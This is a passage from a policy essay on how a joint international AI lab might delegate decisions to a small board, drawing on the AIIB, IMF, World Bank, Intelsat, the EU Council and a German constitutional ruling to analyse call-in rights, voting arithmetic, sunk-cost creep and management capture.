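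The right still has some use, because staff who know that any of 12 directors can demand a hearing have a reason to prepare every project as if one would. De Silva compared ten pairs of projects, one in each pair approved by the board and the other by the president, and found no systematic difference in how well staff had prepared them. The evidence is limited because the review came from the bank's own evaluation unit and most of the projects were too recent to have results. The president's projects had fewer problems once under way, but that comparison proves little because the directors keep the riskier projects.

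De Silva worries that directors will not be able to read everything in two weeks as the number of projects rises. The average load looks manageable. The bank approved 57 projects in 2025 (AIIB, 2026). If the president had approved half of them, and each was open to call-in for 14 days after the final summary, about one would have been open at any time. But projects bunch together. Directors called in all four of the large policy loans within three weeks in the autumn of 2023, when the bank was hurrying to use a pandemic fund before it closed. The two-week limit is most likely to fail in such periods, when mistakes are also most likely.

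De Silva proposes that the bank occasionally send a randomly chosen project to the full board. This would help because staff can learn from past cases what directors tend to call in. A lab could do the same with a few of its routine releases each year.

Delegation saved the directors' time but did not speed up projects. Directors spent 34 per cent of their time on projects in early 2017, a year in which the bank approved 15, and 22 per cent in 2023, when it approved 50. Excluding pandemic loans, government-backed projects took an average of 18.7 months when approved by the president and 16.5 when approved by the board. Two very slow cases explain the difference, and without them the president's average falls to 15.2 months. Most of the time went on preparation, which is the same whoever approves the project.

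### Call-in and urgent decisions

A waiting period of 14 days is harmless for a road but would use up all the time available for the most urgent decisions at an AI lab. Suppose that the waiting period lasts *W* days, that members call in a fraction *c* of decisions, and that the council then needs another *A* days to decide. On average,

delay = *W* + *c* × *A*

With a two-day waiting period and the AIIB's call-in rate of about one in five, the average delay is nearly 17 days if a called-in decision has to wait for an ordinary session of a quarterly council, which makes *A* about 74 days. The average falls to three days if the council can hold a special meeting within five days.

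Individual delays differ widely from the average. With the quarterly council, four in five decisions take effect after two days, but one in five waits two and a half months, and those are probably the decisions governments care about most. A call-in right therefore suits urgent decisions only if the council can also meet at short notice. If members called in every decision, the delay would be *W* + *A*, and the lab would do better to go straight to the council.

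The rules also have to specify what happens while a decision is pending. If the decision is whether to restart a model after a safety shutdown, the model should stay off. If an order excludes some members' staff, the board might need to take a temporary measure at once, such as moving the work to another site, and let the council reverse it.

With these provisions, the third premise holds for measures that the lab can undo and for those that can wait a few days. It fails for an action that is both irreversible and needed within hours. Few decisions at a lab seem to be like that, though a public warning about a stolen model might be one.

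### Who settles reserved decisions in practice

A council may formally keep a decision and still leave the substance to others. The Council of the European Union is the best-studied case. Ministers adopt the "A" items on its agenda together without debate, because officials have already agreed on them, and discuss the "B" items. Textbooks long repeated an estimate that officials in working groups settled about 70 per cent of Council business and Coreper another 15 to 20 per cent, which left ministers with 10 to 15 per cent.

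In *Who Decides in the Council of the European Union?* (2008), the political scientist Frank Häge traced legislative proposals through the Council and found that ministers were directly involved considerably more often than the usual estimate implied, though officials still settled more than half of the acts without them. Since then, more EU laws have come out of closed talks with the European Parliament. This has probably strengthened the ambassadors, because Coreper can approve the Council's negotiating position for those talks.

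Counts of this kind give a technical change to a customs rule the same weight as a reform of farm subsidies, so ministers may discuss most of the important acts even if they discuss few acts overall. The same effect appears on a smaller scale at the AIIB, where the president approved 38 per cent of projects in 2023 but only 26 per cent of the money.

A minister who says nothing at the meeting may still have influenced the decision. Officials negotiate under instructions and know roughly what their minister will accept. Any minister can also ask for an "A" item to be taken off the list for further discussion, and it is taken off unless the Council decides otherwise. This is close to a call-in right, and it gives officials a reason to settle only what ministers would have settled themselves.

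The EU's experience suggests that reserving a decision for ministers does not ensure that they will think about it. Reserving many decisions may make them think less about each, since ministers with forty items on the agenda will discuss only three. A joint lab would give its ministers more control in practice by reserving a short list of decisions and requiring a debate on each.

### Many small decisions

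These limits all apply to one decision at a time, but a lab can commit itself to something large through a series of small steps. For example, the council may reserve the decision to approve a training run, but the lab has to secure electricity, order chips, rent a building and hire engineers months before the council votes. Each contract can be below the board's ceiling and sensible, since waiting would delay the run if the council approved it. By the time of the vote, refusing may mean abandoning most of a data centre.

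The effect does not depend on anyone trying to deceive the council. Suppose that the whole run would cost *C* and be worth *B* to the member governments, with *C* greater than *B*, so that a well-informed council would refuse it at the start. Once the lab has spent an amount *S* that it cannot recover, finishing costs only *C* − *S*. The council should then approve the run if *B* is greater than *C* − *S*, which means that

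*S* > *C* − *B*

If the run costs 500 million euros and is worth 400 million, approving it becomes rational once the lab has sunk a little over 100 million. Three contracts of 40 million each, all under a ceiling of 50 million, would be enough. The governments would then be right to approve the run, but they would still lose 100 million overall. The closer the project is to breaking even, the less the lab has to sink before approval becomes rational.

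When governments object to a run because of its danger rather than its cost, money already spent should not affect their judgement. It probably will, because an empty data centre is a visible loss with a known price, while the danger is a matter of opinion.

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) sometimes lends a government money to prepare a project before approving the project itself. Advances for any one project may not total more than 10 per cent of the planned financing or $10 million, whichever is less, and the bank can still refuse the project afterwards (AIIB). The cap on the total matters more than a cap on each advance, because it prevents a series of advances from growing without limit.

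At other banks, the board approves a series as a whole and leaves the individual decisions to management. Since 1995, the board of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development has approved "frameworks" with an overall limit, within which management approves individual projects. De Silva reports that projects under these frameworks made up 54 per cent of the bank's projects in 2017. The Asian Development Bank's board similarly approves the total for a large programme, which management then releases in parts. CERN follows the same principle when it approves a project before its contracts.

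A joint lab could adopt both methods. The board would approve early contracts for a run up to a cumulative limit, beyond which the lab would need the council's consent. The limit should count money the lab cannot get back, including cancellation fees, not the contract price. A billion-euro chip order that the lab can cancel for a two per cent fee commits it to 20 million euros, whereas a 60-million-euro cable to a remote site commits it to the full sum. The limit has to be low to stay below *C* − *B*, which nobody knows in advance. The lab would also need a rule against splitting purchases, like the one in EU procurement law, though it would catch only deliberate splitting.

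Spending is easier to control than technical change, because amounts of money can be added up. A lab can also reach a dangerous capability through a series of small technical changes, none of which looks important. Suppose the board may approve any new version of a model that scores at most 5 points higher than the last on a test of hacking ability. After six versions, the model could score 30 points higher, even though every approval followed the rule.

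The AIIB's directors faced a mild form of this in December 2023. In 2021 they had approved a loan to make and distribute Covid-19 vaccines in China, and the borrower now wanted to develop a drug instead. The shift was easy to notice because it came in one step. The president sent the change back to the board, where most directors accepted it, but some remarked that they had approved the original project in very different circumstances.

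A lab can prevent gradual drift by comparing each version with the last one the full council approved, not the last one the board approved. The board could still release small improvements quickly, but only up to a total of 5 points. Anything beyond that would need the council's approval, which would set a new starting point.

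## Whether a few members can approve on behalf of all

The fourth premise is that a standing body's approval counts as the approval of the member governments. Governments can make this legally binding by agreeing to it beforehand. The members of the United Nations did so in the Charter, so the Security Council's decisions bind all 193 of them, including the 178 that have no seat on it at any given time. A joint AI lab's founding treaty could do the same, and a government that had ratified it would have a weak legal case for ignoring the board.

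The political side is harder, because a government that dislikes a decision it had no vote on can still hold back money, recall its scientists or leave. *Small State Influence at the IMF Executive Board* (Luongo, 2025) cites research showing that states denied fair representation at the World Bank created and joined other development banks. The premise that a few members can approve on behalf of all therefore depends on how often a small body would approve something that most members oppose, and on whether those members would put up with it.

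### A board drawn by lot

Suppose that a council of 20 equal members fills a board of five by lot. If *K* of the 20 favour a proposal, the probability that exactly *k* of them are on the board is

C(*K*, *k*) × C(20 − *K*, 5 − *k*) / C(20, 5)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. There are 15,504 possible boards. If 8 governments favour the proposal, the full council would reject it, but 3,696 of the possible boards contain three supporters, 840 contain four and 56 contain five. A simple majority of the board would therefore approve the proposal about 30 per cent of the time, against the wishes of 12 governments.

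Requiring four votes out of five cuts this to about 6 per cent, but it also blocks more proposals that the council wants. If 14 of the 20 governments are in favour, the board approves 87 per cent of the time by simple majority, but only 52 per cent of the time if four votes are needed. The table also includes a board of nine for comparison.

| Votes needed on the board | Chance of approval if 8 of 20 favour | Chance of approval if 14 of 20 favour |
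|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 30% | 87% |
| 4 of 5 | 6% | 52% |
| 5 of 9 | 20% | 96% |
| 6 of 9 | 4% | 78% |

Requiring six votes out of nine does better on both counts than requiring four out of five, so adding four seats helps more than setting a stricter threshold on a five-seat board. Neither rule guarantees that most of the council agrees, which would take at least 11 votes in favour and therefore a board with at least 11 seats.

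Regional quotas can make a board more representative than a random draw would. Reserving seats for the states with the most advanced technology could make it less representative if those states tend to agree with each other. For example, governments with large AI companies of their own may all have the same commercial reason to object when a lab decides whether to publish a model.

### Groups that share a seat

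Constituencies represent every government on the board, but they can still let a minority of governments decide a vote. Suppose 15 members are divided into five groups of three, and each group's director votes as most of the group wishes. Two governments in each of three groups can then decide three of the five votes, so six members can outvote the other nine.

With random groups this would be rare. If exactly six governments favour a proposal, only about 5 per cent of the possible arrangements give them three groups, though with seven in favour the figure is already 29 per cent. But governments choose their partners, and a large member with some foresight can join a group that it expects to dominate. In general, *m* groups of *s* members, both odd numbers, can approve something with the support of only

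(*m* + 1)/2 × (*s* + 1)/2

governments. For 25 groups of seven, that is 52 governments out of 175, or 30 per cent, and the share approaches a quarter as the numbers grow.

A supermajority of four of the five directors works well here because it requires at least 8 of the 15 governments, a majority, to be in favour. However, four governments, two in each of two groups, can block a decision that the other 11 want.

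All of this assumes that directors follow the majority of their group. Murilo Portugal, then an IMF director, observed in *Improving IMF Governance and Increasing the Influence of Developing Countries* (2005) that directors who represent several countries may have more freedom to choose their position, and that people often ask how those countries hold them to account. If each director followed only their own government, three of the 15 governments could decide a board vote.

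Luongo cites the memoir of Edwin Mtei, a former Tanzanian finance minister who represented a group of mostly English-speaking African states at the IMF. Mtei spent much of his early time on the board working on a loan programme for Tanzania, and wrote that he could attend properly to his wider duties only once it was settled. Some governments give up their turn to represent their group altogether. According to Luongo, the Central Asian states in Switzerland's group do this and receive Swiss aid in return.

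Directors' workloads are also uneven. IMF constituencies range from two to 23 members. *World Bank shareholding review must deliver a better deal for African governments* (2025), by the campaign group Bretton Woods Project, points out that World Bank directors from rich countries often represent one state with strong technical ministries, while African directors face many procedural and administrative constraints. In an AI lab, a director representing 20 states could hardly consult them all within a 12-hour deadline.

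A lab that needed constituencies could avoid most of the arithmetic problem by letting directors split their votes, which the IMF forbids. Five directors would then cast 15 votes, and a proposal that only six members supported would lose nine to six.

### Votes by share at Intelsat

Another approach is to weight members' votes by how much they contribute financially or use the service, so that a few seats can represent most of an organisation's business. Intelsat, which built and ran the first global system of communications satellites, worked this way, and some plans for a joint AI lab copy it.

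Intelsat's interim rules of 1964 set each member's votes by its expected share of the traffic. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 per cent and could never fall below 50.5. But for fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed 12.5 points from other members. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 points, so the European members could delay such a decision but not block it permanently.

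The permanent rules are in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), which came into force in 1973. A member's investment share followed its use of the satellites. Any member whose share reached a minimum had a seat on the Board of Governors, and smaller members could combine their shares to reach it. An annual meeting adjusted the minimum so that there were about 20 such seats. A group of at least five small members from one region could also have a seat, whatever its combined share, but there could be no more than five of these regional seats.

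Governors' votes were roughly proportional to investment share, but no governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the total, and any excess was split equally among the other governors. On a board of 25, a governor entitled to 52 per cent would have lost 12 percentage points, and each of the other 24 would have gained half a point.

The board tried to decide unanimously. If it failed, it could approve a substantive proposal in either of two ways:

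- at least four governors voted in favour, and together held at least two-thirds of the votes
- all the governors except three voted in favour, whatever their share

The first route stopped one or two members with large shares of the vote from approving a proposal alone. The second stopped them from blocking one alone, since a member with 40 per cent of the votes could keep the others from reaching two-thirds but could not stop a proposal that everyone else supported. To block a proposal for certain, a group needed more than a third of the votes and at least four governors. The rule still allowed four governors out of 25 to bind the rest if one had 40 per cent of the votes and the other three had 9 per cent each.

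A lab that copies these numbers should adjust them to the size of its board. On a board of 25, "all but three" means 22 governors, or 88 per cent. On a board of eight, it means five, so the five smallest contributors could outvote the three that paid for nearly everything.

The board's vote was also not approval by governments in the ordinary sense, because a state could appoint a telecommunications company to invest and vote in its place. The United States used Comsat, a private company. Governments met in an Assembly of Parties, normally every two years, where each state had one vote and substantive decisions needed two-thirds of those voting. The assembly was the principal organ according to the United Nations text, but it could only send the board views and recommendations on general policy. The board had to consider these and report what it had done about them. Neither body could overrule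 or delay the other on matters within the other's field.

The division made sense for satellites. The board approved budgets and contracts, while the assembly handled treaty amendments, relations with other states and other matters that concerned members mainly as sovereign states. At an AI lab, the urgent decisions are mostly ones that concern members as sovereign states. A government with a two per cent share of the computing budget might accept two per cent of the vote on a chip order, but not on how to respond to the theft of a model that someone could use against it.

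Protections for small members can also shrink over time. Every IMF member receives some basic votes, whatever its size. Murilo Portugal reports that these made up 11.3 per cent of all votes at the start and 15.6 per cent in 1958, but only about 2 per cent by 2005, because their number stayed fixed while the votes based on quotas grew. The IMF's Articles now set them at about 5.5 per cent of the total. A lab that wanted to protect small members should likewise have the treaty set basic votes as a percentage of the total rather than a fixed number.

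As at the IMF, formal votes are rare, which limits what can be inferred from voting weights. Most decisions under Intelsat's interim rules were unanimous, and Global Policy's *World Bank governance reform. "Puppet on a string"?* notes that World Bank bodies almost never vote. But members who know they would lose a vote have less bargaining power, so the weights probably still affect the outcome.

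### What a seat is worth

If board members use their seats to obtain benefits, governments without seats have a further reason to distrust the board's decisions. They may suspect that a member was paid to vote for a proposal, or that the board divides the organisation's resources among its own members.

The evidence is best for the Security Council. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) compared the aid each developing country received while it held a temporary seat with what it received in other years between 1946 and 2001. They allowed for worldwide changes from year to year and for regional trends. A seat raised American aid by 59 per cent on average and UN development aid by 8 per cent. Both estimates are imprecise. The American increase is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the true UN increase could easily be zero.

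The timing of the aid is more convincing. Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years into three groups by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Security Council. Members that served in the quietest years received no extra American aid, while those that served in the busiest years received nearly 170 per cent more. The estimate falls to about 110 per cent in a smaller sample with a control for national income. Countries campaign for seats years ahead and cannot know whether a war will break out during their term, so the difference is hard to explain by the kind of country that wins a seat. Aid also rose in the year of the election and fell back soon after the term ended. If the seat had raised aid only by drawing attention to a country's poverty, the increase should have lasted longer.

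A temporary member of the Security Council has very little formal power. Kuziemko and Werker cite one standard measure that gives each permanent member 19.6 per cent of the power and each temporary member less than 0.2 per cent. The United States still seems to have paid for temporary members' support. Even if all five permanent members agree, they need four more votes, and a broad majority makes a decision look more legitimate. The United States also cut Yemen's aid after Yemen refused to support the use of force against Iraq.

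The World Bank's directors exercise powers delegated by its governors, according to the bank's *Board Facts*, so its board is closer to what a joint lab might have. Kaja and Werker (2010), in *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance*, compared funding for developing countries on the board with funding for those off it. Countries on the board could expect more than twice as much from the bank's main lending arm, an average of $60 million extra. The extra funding was larger when loans were in high demand, especially for countries in the most influential seats. Kaja and Werker attribute it more to informal boardroom norms than to votes, which is consistent with the board hardly ever voting.

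They found that board membership had no significant effect on funding from the arm that gives cheap loans and grants to the poorest countries. Board members had received more from that arm too until about 1989, but the advantage disappeared as the bank came to rely more on staff ratings of each country's policies. Misum (2022), a research centre at the Stockholm School of Economics, reports a similar contrast within countries. During a country's term on the Security Council, regions that shared its leader's ethnicity received more World Bank projects, mainly from the lending arm, which follows fixed rules less closely.

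*Foreign aid funnel?* later tested whether the Security Council findings could be a statistical accident. It reshuffled the dates of countries' terms many times and measured how often the reshuffled terms produced an equally strong link with aid. The test largely confirmed the earlier results. It addresses the risk of false positives, but it cannot rule out every other cause of the link.

Luongo raises a deeper problem with comparisons like the one at the World Bank. Skilful governments may be better at winning both seats and money, and a government that expects a crisis may try harder for a seat. To avoid this problem, he studied two African constituencies at the IMF that rotate their seats in an order fixed in advance. Between 1980 and 2019, a country with a director or alternate on the board had about four more loan conditions a year than it otherwise would have had. He argues that these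 extra conditions, which many people would call a burden, are often a favour because most of them help a government survive unpopular reforms, such as those that weaken trade unions. This reading is plausible but not obvious, and it leaves the size of any benefit unclear.

In his data on the two constituencies, an IMF director joined about half (10 of 19) of the loan negotiations with countries that had someone on the board, but only 17 per cent of those with countries that did not. African directors spoke nearly twice as long when the board discussed their home country.

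At an AI lab, the favours might be computing time, early access to models, or the site of a new data centre. The World Bank's experience suggests allocating these by a published formula, so that the board has few favours to give. Giving every state a seat would not be enough to prevent favouritism. At the European Investment Bank, where every member state has a director, a region's chance of receiving a loan rises by about 17 percentage points when someone with ties to the region joins the board.

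A formula does not protect against favours from outside the lab, and a small board is easy to influence. With eight supporters among 20 governments, a proposal has a 30 per cent chance of passing a randomly drawn board of five. If its backers can win over one opponent on the board, the chance rises to 69 per cent, whereas in the full council they would have to win over three. If the board requires four votes out of five, winning over one opponent raises the chance from 6 to 30 per cent.

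### Nine members of the Bundestag

In 2011 the German parliament, the Bundestag, faced a problem much like the one a standing body is meant to solve. Many measures of the euro area's temporary rescue fund needed its consent, and financial markets might move before some 620 members could debate them. A new law let nine members of the budget committee decide urgent or confidential cases for the whole house. Two members of parliament, Peter Danckert and Swen Schulz, challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court.

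The court suspended the arrangement in October 2011 and struck down most of it on 28 February 2012. It held that decisions on the budget belong to parliament as a whole and that every member has an equal right to take part in them. Parliament may exclude members only to protect another interest of constitutional rank, and only as far as that interest requires. The law went much further than necessary by excluding nearly all members from decisions on a wide range of emergency measures.

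The judges allowed one exception, when the fund planned to buy government bonds from investors on the open market. If traders learned of the plan in advance, prices would move and the purchase might fail. Because even the plan's existence had to stay secret, a very small committee could approve it.

This reasoning does not apply legally to a council of states. Members of the Bundestag represent the whole German people and hold their rights under the constitution, so a majority of their colleagues cannot take those rights away, but a state can give up its vote by treaty. A government without a seat also still has its parliament, courts and ministries, whereas a member of parliament shut out of a vote has lost the main way to influence the decision.

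It is still useful for founders to test whether there is a good reason to exclude each member. Urgency alone is a weak reason, because the lab can call all 20 delegates to a secure video meeting about as quickly as five. Secrecy is a better one, because each additional delegate involves more assistants and ministers, and more telephones that somebody might tap. After a theft of model weights, a lab might let five governments decide on a covert search for the thief while all 20 decide whether to shut down the servers.

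The ruling could also directly affect a lab that has Germany as a member. If a board decision exposed the German budget to large new liabilities, the German delegate might need the Bundestag's consent before voting. Each delegate's authority to vote depends on national rules, and other parliaments have their own.

### A seat for everyone, and six empty chairs

In November 1947, the UN General Assembly created an Interim Committee, soon known as the Little Assembly, to work between its annual sessions. Every member state had a seat and one vote, so the committee did not rely on a few members to represent the rest, as a small board does.

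The Soviet Union and five allied members refused to take part. They regarded the committee as an illegal way to bypass the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The complaint had some basis, because the United States, which had proposed the committee, wanted a body that could act when that veto blocked the Council.

The Interim Committee faced an important test within months, when a commission asked it for advice on Korea. The Assembly had sent the commission to observe elections throughout the country, but the Soviet authorities would not let it into the north. On 26 February 1948 the committee voted 31 to 2, with 11 abstentions, to advise the commission to observe elections in the parts of the country it could reach. South Korea voted in May, and in December the Assembly recognised the new government there. The committee gave a timely answer between Assembly sessions, but the Soviet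 bloc never accepted the decision as its own.

The committee fell out of use over the following years. In 1950 the Assembly gave itself the right to meet in emergency session within 24 hours, which removed much of the need for a committee that met between sessions.

Having a seat on a committee therefore does not make its decisions a government's own if that government rejects the committee itself. The Assembly had set up the committee by majority vote, against the wishes of the members who later stayed away. A joint lab should establish its standing body in the founding treaty, which every member has to ratify, rather than leave the council to create one during its first serious quarrel.

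### Making a small board acceptable

If a lab grows from eight founders to 20 members and wants a board of five or nine, it has several ways to make the governments without seats accept the board's decisions.

*Rotation* is the usual arrangement. With 20 members, five seats and two-year terms, each state serves for two years and then waits six. This spreads the benefits of a seat unevenly, since some states will serve in quiet years. Six years is also a long wait when a lab's most important decisions might all come within one or two terms. In a larger group, where 23 states share one two-year seat, a full round takes 46 years.

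Rotating board seats can let a minority of the council win approval for an irreversible decision, because it can bring the proposal back to each new board. Suppose that 8 of 20 governments want to publish a model's weights, that nobody changes position, and that each government serves once in four successive boards of five. The eight supporters never have a majority only if exactly two of them sit on each board. The chance of that is 10⁴/C(20, 8), or about 8 per cent. If the supporters can bring the proposal back each term, they have a 92 per cent chance of getting it approved, although the full council would have refused every time. Requiring four votes out of five reduces this to 23 per cent, which is still too high for an irreversible action.

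*Open attendance* lets governments without seats listen and speak, as WHO's board does. It is easy to arrange, and it lets them learn what board members learn, including who argued for what. A delegate in the room can also correct a mistake about his or her own country. But a government that speaks and loses, without having a vote, may be angrier than one that never heard the discussion. Attendance is worth much more when combined with a call-in right, because the 12 opponents in the earlier example could then take the proposal to the full council before it took effect. Open attendance does not work for secret matters, which will include some of the most urgent ones.

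*Supermajorities* suit decisions to release a model but not decisions to shut one down. With a four-fifths rule on a board of five, two governments can block any action, so a company or foreign state that wants to keep a model running needs to persuade only two delegations.

*A seat for a specially affected state* supplements the other methods. Under the UN Charter, a member whose interests are specially affected may join the Security Council's discussion without a vote. If the Council wants to use a state's troops, that state may take part in deciding how to use them. The IMF lets a member send a representative to board discussions of matters that particularly affect it.

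For a lab, this would work well when a decision falls mainly on one or two governments, such as closing a data centre on a member's territory or barring its nationals from a project. The host could have a temporary vote, which would be one of six on a board that normally has five. It works less well for a release, because a dangerous model might affect every member, and every member could then claim a seat. A state also should not vote on whether it should be accused of theft. The treaty would have to list the cases that qualify and name somebody, perhaps the council's lawyer, to settle doubtful claims within hours. Otherwise, the argument over who may vote could last longer than the emergency.

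## Whether the standing body or the staff decide

Even if every member government accepts the board's votes as its own, the board may only be confirming what management has already chosen. The fifth premise, that the standing body makes the decision itself, is hard to test from outside, because a board that firmly controls its staff and a board that approves papers unread can both leave a long record of unanimous approvals.

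### Inspections and complaints

An agent usually knows more about its work than the principal that hired it, so a principal that wants to keep control has to find out what the agent is doing. It can inspect the work regularly, whether or not anything seems wrong, or it can rely on complaints from the people whom the work affects. Political scientists call the first method police patrols and the second fire alarms. Inspections take a lot of time and effort, since most of them find nothing. Relying on complaints takes the principal little effort, but they arrive after the harm has begun, and only if the people affected can tell who caused it.

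An AI lab's board would soon learn from complaints if a service kept failing its users. Complaints would be much less likely to alert it that an unreleased model had learned to break into power stations, because nobody outside the lab would have seen it happen. The lab's employees are most likely to know, so they need a way to reach the board without going through their managers. In 2008, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that the Fund had no channel for complaints about its most senior officials that kept the source confidential.

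A standing body is also an agent, because it acts for the full council. The council has to know what the body is doing, and the body has to know what management is doing. If the body knows only what management tells it, the council learns little by inspecting the body, because it gets management's account at second hand.

At the IMF in 2008, accountability was weak both between the governors and the Executive Board and between the board and the Managing Director. The governors had set no standards for the board and received only an annual report from it. More than half of the board members who answered a survey thought the arrangements for holding the board to account were inadequate or nonexistent. The board had no agreed standards for the Managing Director and did not formally review his work. It could dismiss him in principle, but no rule specified when or how.

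### The 2008 evaluation of the IMF

These findings come from *Governance of the IMF* (2008), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which works independently of the Fund's management. The evaluation drew on interviews with 29 current and former directors, three surveys, and 15 background papers, including Martinez-Diaz's comparison of boards. Finance ministries and central banks in 117 countries replied to the surveys, as did 57 per cent of current and recent board members and 44 per cent of senior staff. Much of the evidence is therefore opinion, and directors who say they have too little influence have an interest in getting more. Other findings rest on records, such as the minutes showing who attended meetings.

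The evaluators' main criticism was that the board was too busy helping to run the Fund to supervise it properly. The board reviewed and approved almost every management decision. A director who has approved a policy is also badly placed to blame management for it later. The arrangement had been workable when 12 directors oversaw 355 staff, but by 2008 there were 24 directors and about 2,600 staff.

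The board met for nearly 400 hours a year and spent about half of that time on individual countries. In 2006 an average of four directors attended each regular review of a member's economy, and alternates and advisers filled the other 20 seats. Only a fifth of board members thought the board added significant value to these reviews, and about as many thought it added nothing or made them worse. Meanwhile, no board committee was responsible for overseeing financial management or personnel policy.

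Turnover made supervision harder. Between 1990 and 2007, the median director served 23 months, and board members said a newcomer needed six months to a year to become fully effective. A typical director therefore spent a quarter to half of the term learning the job, although some had served as alternates first. But some board members thought directors who stayed for many years came to identify with the staff.

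The board also lacked some skills governments wanted. About 90 per cent of the national authorities surveyed considered knowledge of the financial sector essential in a director, yet directors and staff both rated it among the board's weakest skills. The evaluators published this a few months before the financial crisis of autumn 2008. There were no standard job descriptions, and only 15 per cent of directors said they had wide latitude in choosing their senior advisers and advisers.

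The evaluators also described a "chilling effect", in which governments avoided criticising the staff for fear of repercussions. Among directors from low-income countries, 67 per cent felt they could criticise the staff only rarely or only on some issues, compared with 36 per cent of all board members. These countries were the most likely to need a loan. In a joint AI lab, governments without strong AI companies of their own would depend most on the lab for models and computing time, and they might be just as cautious.

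The evaluators still rated effectiveness as the best feature of the Fund's governance, and gave part of the credit to tight central control by management. In a major crisis, senior officials from a few governments, often the seven largest Western economies, worked out the strategy with management in private meetings and conference calls. The board saw the package only when it was nearly complete. Governments did decide in these cases, but most of them took no part. A board can therefore lose control of a decision to a few of its own members as well as to the staff.

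### What had changed by 2018

Ten years later, an update from the same office, *Governance of the IMF* (Kim, de Las Casas and Abrams, 2018), found that procedures had improved but that who had influence had changed much less. The board had begun to evaluate itself, and it exchanged feedback with the Managing Director every year. A new risk office reported to the board and management. Directors also spent more time in informal sessions, where they could comment on proposals before staff settled them.

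| | 2008 evaluation | 2018 update |
|---|---|---|
| Median term of a director | 23 months (1990–2007) | About 21 months (recent years) |
| Share of board time in informal sessions | 15% | 35% (2010–17) |
| Board respondents who thought the board had and used adequate means to assess management | 2% | 17% |
| Response rate in the survey of the board | 57% | 29% |

The rise from 2 to 17 per cent is only a rough guide, because only 59 people answered the second survey and it also covered directors' advisers. The fall in the length of directors' terms is firmer evidence, and it went against the 2008 recommendation to lengthen them to three years. More than 80 per cent of the board respondents wanted a minimum term, but governments decide, and those that share a seat want their turn in it.

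Many directors still thought that management dominated, mainly because it controlled the agenda and the flow of information. Some said they had struggled to get items onto the agenda despite having the right to. They also felt that the board's secretary, a member of the Fund's staff, served management first. By contrast, nine in ten senior staff respondents said they consulted directors early.

The directors themselves had rejected some of the remedies. In 2016 a few of them proposed board committees on risk and personnel, but neither the Managing Director nor most other directors supported the idea. The directors also unanimously opposed the 2008 evaluators' call for them to withdraw from daily business. They argued that a board can only tell whether staff are following a policy by looking at how they apply it to particular countries. This is a good argument for inspecting cases, but a board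 can inspect a sample without approving every case.

### Why boards rarely refuse

IMF directors hardly ever vote down a loan programme, according to *The IMF Executive Board and the Euro Area Crisis* (de Las Casas, 2016). Reliable counts of refusals are hard to find for either the IMF or the World Bank, and formal votes are rare at both. Counts would also miss changes staff make after a director objects in an informal session or a corridor.

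Boards do sometimes refuse management's proposals. In July 2000 the World Bank's directors rejected management's plan to continue a project to resettle about 58,000 farmers in Qinghai, in western China, on land where Tibetans and Mongols lived. A campaign group had complained about the project, and the bank's Inspection Panel had investigated and found that staff broke the bank's policies. China withdrew its request for the money. The directors could overrule management partly because the panel had given them a second account of the facts.

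There are two common explanations for why a board rarely refuses proposals. The board may approve whatever staff bring, or staff may anticipate objections and bring only proposals that will pass. Even in the second case, the proposals may be far from what the board wants, because staff need only work out what it will tolerate.

Suppose a lab's board thinks €500 million is the right amount to spend on a training run and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. Management wants to spend €1.2 billion. If management proposes a single figure and refusal means no run, the board will accept anything up to €1 billion, because €1 billion is as far from €500 million as zero is. Management therefore proposes slightly less than €1 billion, and the board approves it. If the board also considers the embarrassment and delay of refusing as bad as another €100 million of overspending, it will accept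 up to €1.1 billion.

In this example the board has a veto, which management respects and the board never needs to use, yet the lab spends almost twice what the board wanted. If the board could amend the proposal, it would choose €500 million. But it would first need to know whether a run of that size made technical sense, and management might be the only party able to tell it. Requiring every proposal to include a smaller alternative would help only if somebody other than management checked that the alternative was serious.

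Staff seem to respond to board members, since countries with a seat often receive favourable treatment, as Luongo notes. This counts against seeing the board as a pure rubber stamp, because a seat on a board without influence would be worth nothing. But it shows that members can obtain things for themselves, which is different from controlling policy together. Kim and colleagues take a similar view of the IMF, where staff proposals are likely to favour the interests of the largest shareholders because a proposal needs a majority.

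If a board always approves, management may also ask why it needs to consult the board. In July 2017 a World Bank department proposed delegating some of the board's project reviews and approvals to management, to make the bank more agile. The Bretton Woods Project objected in *World Bank board oversight mechanisms derailed* (2017) that the directors should be doing more checking. Both positions are reasonable. If the directors were adding nothing, leaving them out would save the bank time, but it would also give them even less reason to learn about the projects.

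### Greece, May 2010

On 9 May 2010 the IMF's board approved a €30 billion loan to Greece. The loan was more than 32 times the country's quota, the highest multiple in the Fund's history at that point. For exceptionally large loans, the rules required management to consult directors early, so that they would never have to choose between approving a finished deal and making it collapse. De Las Casas found that management complied with the wording of these rules but defeated their purpose.

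The board met informally eight times before the vote. Directors asked repeatedly how much the Fund would lend, but management did not tell them until 2 May, the day euro-area finance ministers announced the programme. When some directors asked whether private creditors should share the losses, staff replied that restructuring the debt had never been under discussion. The full papers arrived on 5 and 6 May, three or four days before the vote.

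By then, refusing the loan would have meant overruling the staff, abandoning a member in trouble and risking a wider panic. Governments with almost a third of the votes had already committed themselves in public. Some of the directors de Las Casas interviewed called the board a "theatrical exercise".

Governments still had a part in the decision. European leaders had agreed in March that the Fund would pay a substantial share of any rescue. Many directors had doubts about the programme but voted for it on instructions from home, which is how political approval is supposed to work. The governments that lost out were mostly non-European and learned the terms too late to influence them. Directors generally believed that earlier information would have changed the final decision little or not at all, but would have reduced the impression that Greece was getting special treatment.

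Management said so little partly because it feared leaks, and the board had a history of them. An AI lab's management would have more reason to fear leaks, because an attacker could learn from a leaked test report what a model can do. Founders should settle in advance who on the board may see such reports, since management could otherwise withhold them whenever secrecy was convenient.

### Resident, non-resident and dual boards

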